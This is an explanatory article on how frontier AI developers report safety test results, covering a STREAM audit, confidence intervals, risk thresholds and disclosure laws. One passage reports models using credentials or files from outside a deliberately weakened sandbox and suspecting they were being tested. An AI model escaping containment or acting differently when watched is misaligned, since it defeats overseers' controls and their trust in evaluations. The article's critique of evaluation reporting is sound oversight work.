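Reed and colleagues used STREAM to audit three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently. All three authors then discussed the scores and sent them to the companies for comment.

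Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for the test, but it left out human experts' scores, which the other two reports included. Readers need both to judge whether a model's lead over experts could be due to chance. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

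None of the reports stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. But a reader could not tell how many tests a model would have to fail, or which ones, before its developer rated it as more dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative, non-binding set of test results that would lead to that rating.

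The audit covered three reports from one season, all from companies already among the most open. Reed and colleagues' overall impression is that model reports have become more detailed over time.

### What recent reports include

Recent reports include more numbers, but the level of detail still varies between results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives an interval for the model's refusals of biological attack prompts, but doesn't say how many runs were in the test behind "0% of cases".

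Anthropic's latest release, in November 2026, is one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The company tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

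Anthropic gave the number of scenarios, so readers can calculate the interval, which is about 2.4% to 4.0% if the scenarios are independent. Chance could easily explain the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not the fall from 21%. The rate does not describe ordinary use, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

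The biological results come from much smaller samples. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, quotes results from two exercises with 16 participants each. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the other, on rare-earth elements, 14 said the same. The Wilson interval for 13 out of 16 is 57% to 93%, and it should be wider if people worked in teams, as at least some did. These results are also only participants' opinions of what they could have done without the model. A comparison group working without it would have shown whether they were right.

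Graders rated no report from the same exercises above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Reed and colleagues could not find that information in 2025.

Some results appear only in words. The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". A reader of the summary can't tell whether that margin is one point or ten. The same summary bases the CB-2 finding partly on the model differing "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. A series of modest differences could add up to a large change that no single comparison shows, just as a series of 3-point gains could.

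### An interval that includes the threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research and development, which depends on whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. thezvi disputes the decision, citing an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits of the analysis, 32 gave a result of 2 or higher.

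The estimate is below the threshold and the upper limit is above it, so the answer depends on which of them the company's rule uses. It also depends on whether the rule covers total acceleration or only the part attributable to AI, which is what Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 refers to. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration to AI use but considers that share very uncertain. If the total pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times the earlier one.

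The choice of models also affects the figure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included data from unreleased models. A reader who saw both figures might think that progress had sped up between the two documents.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the R&D threshold. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models. This statement is compatible with the system card, but someone who read only the card would have misunderstood the company's position. A disclosure should therefore state whether a threshold covers current results, forecasts or both.

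Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the changes since the previous report in its introduction, including new wording for the R&D and novel weapons thresholds. This is useful for readers who follow these definitions over time.

### Checking a finding from outside

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. Outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it. They still found weaknesses in the evidence, and other readers can copy their approach.

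They first counted the people whose judgements supported the conclusion. Much of it rested on experts' assessments of the model's scientific advice, and there may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. If all three judged the model's help inadequate, the formula for tests without failures gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the share of similar experts who would disagree.

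The reviewers then compared people's and the model's resources in the RNA design test, which Dyno Therapeutics had given to job candidates. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which cost $50 at Anthropic's prices. People had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour that the reviewers estimated such specialists are paid. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget, and Anthropic could show whether it does by publishing its scores at several budgets.

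Finally, the reviewers asked who else had seen the evidence. Outside groups had tested the model for other risks, but Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its private evidence on chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers could therefore judge only whether the published evidence supported the conclusion.

When METR reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's August risk report, it had much more access, including to a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report would have had much less basis for disagreeing with Anthropic on that point.

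thezvi notes that METR, an outside tester, evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI R&D than the released model. The early version may be the right one to test for judging risk inside Anthropic, but METR's result probably overstates the released model's ability at AI R&D. STREAM asks developers to identify the version tested and estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model.

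### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes fairly close to requiring a bound for a population. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its 2025 safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to use safety margins that allow for uncertainty. It also asks testers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, so they have to decide who those people are.

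Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. This requirement resembles the STREAM criterion that none of the three audited reports met. But the Code sets no confidence level and no standard list of user groups. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

When large developers release a new frontier model, California's SB 53 requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They must also list the model's intended uses and supported languages. The law does not require an interval, a sample size or a description of the people to whom a result applies. A developer could comply with a short statement that its tests found no significant increase in risk, as long as the statement wasn't misleading.

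New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the California law closely, so the Act leaves much the same gap. A regulator could fill that gap without choosing a statistical method by requiring developers to state, for each test, the population, the sample size and the largest effect the test could not rule out.

### Warning signs for readers

A reader can find many problems in a model report without private data. The table lists common warning signs and a question to ask about each.

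| Warning sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| A percentage without a sample size | How many independent questions, people or attacks produced it? |
| An interval without a method | Does it allow for new questions, or only for new runs of the same ones? |
| "No significant uplift" | How large an increase could the test have missed? |
| "Zero failures" | What is the upper bound, and for which prompts? |
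| "Novices" or "experts" without a description | Who were they, and how did the developer recruit them? |
| A relative change, such as "55% fewer" | What were the two rates? |
| Two models in one chart | Did they have the same tools, safeguards and reasoning effort? |
| One average for all users | Which group has the highest upper bound, and which groups are missing? |
| "Did not cross the threshold" | What result would have crossed it, and when did the developer decide that? |
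| A list of outside testers | What did they see, and could they publish a disagreement? |

Relative changes need particular care because a developer can describe the same result in several ways. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Help Net Security describes this as a relative increase of 10.2%. It is also a gain of 8.3 percentage points, or a 44% fall in the share of flaws missed. All three are accurate, and a reader who has both rates can calculate any of them.

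The article also reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that the company considers the safeguards equally robust. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know, for each model, how many blocked requests were harmless and how many dangerous requests got through.

Sometimes a reader can check a published estimate with just a calculator. Yu and colleagues propose estimating how often users meet harmful answers by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. For Claude 3 Haiku, they combine refusal rates from a benchmark with request rates from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four published results don't match the product of their inputs.

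| Type of request | Not refused | Share of all requests | Published product | Recalculated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

The corrected figures still support the paper's main point, that similar refusal rates can accompany very different exposure. But sexual content replaces violence as the largest category, so a developer that relied on the published figures might work on the wrong safeguard first. Readers can spot the mistake only because Yu and colleagues published their inputs along with their results, as developers should too.

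### Objections to disclosure

Developers object that a detailed disclosure can help attackers or competitors. The objection is strong for test questions, elicitation techniques and some subgroup results, but weak for sample sizes and intervals, which are almost useless to an attacker. STREAM allows a developer to leave out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms in the report what it has checked. A developer can also redact part of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, and still show how difficult the question is.

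METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction with outside attestation works. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence Anthropic removed.

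Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

His argument is plausible for training methods, but METR itself found much of the removed evidence hard to interpret. A second reviewer with the same access would help, especially if someone other than the developer chose it, because a developer can pick a more agreeable reviewer next time.

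The work involved is a better objection to running more tests than to describing the ones a developer has already run. Calculating an interval takes minutes, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria. Recruiting another 200 people for a new population could take months. A reporting rule should therefore require developers to name the populations they did not test, without requiring them to test every one. STREAM also lets developers give less detail on tests that play little part in the safety decision, which leaves more time for the tests that matter more.

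A precise-looking bound can give a weak test more authority than it deserves. If volunteers are poor stand-ins for attackers, "25 points, at 95% confidence" may mislead people more than "we are not sure". Model M's disclosure therefore includes the developer's lower confidence in the bound. Leaving out the interval doesn't solve the problem, because a bare estimate of 15 points looks even more precise. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They recommend calling such results observed frequencies instead of probabilities. Where a conclusion rests on a few experts' opinions, the developer should leave out the interval and report how many experts there were and how far they disagreed.

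Lawyers may also worry that a published upper bound will become evidence against the company. If someone used Model M in an attack, victims could point out that the developer had known the uplift might be as high as 25 points and released the model anyway. Lawyers may prefer "no significant uplift" because it is vaguer and harder to prove false. But withholding the bound has legal risks too, particularly for a company that sells shares, because such a company has to warn investors about material risks.

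SB 53 offers a partial remedy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not protect developers from negligence claims by victims. Lawmakers could make vague assurances legally riskier than honest bounds by giving broader protection to good-faith estimates that later prove wrong, if the developer published the sample size, method and assumptions.
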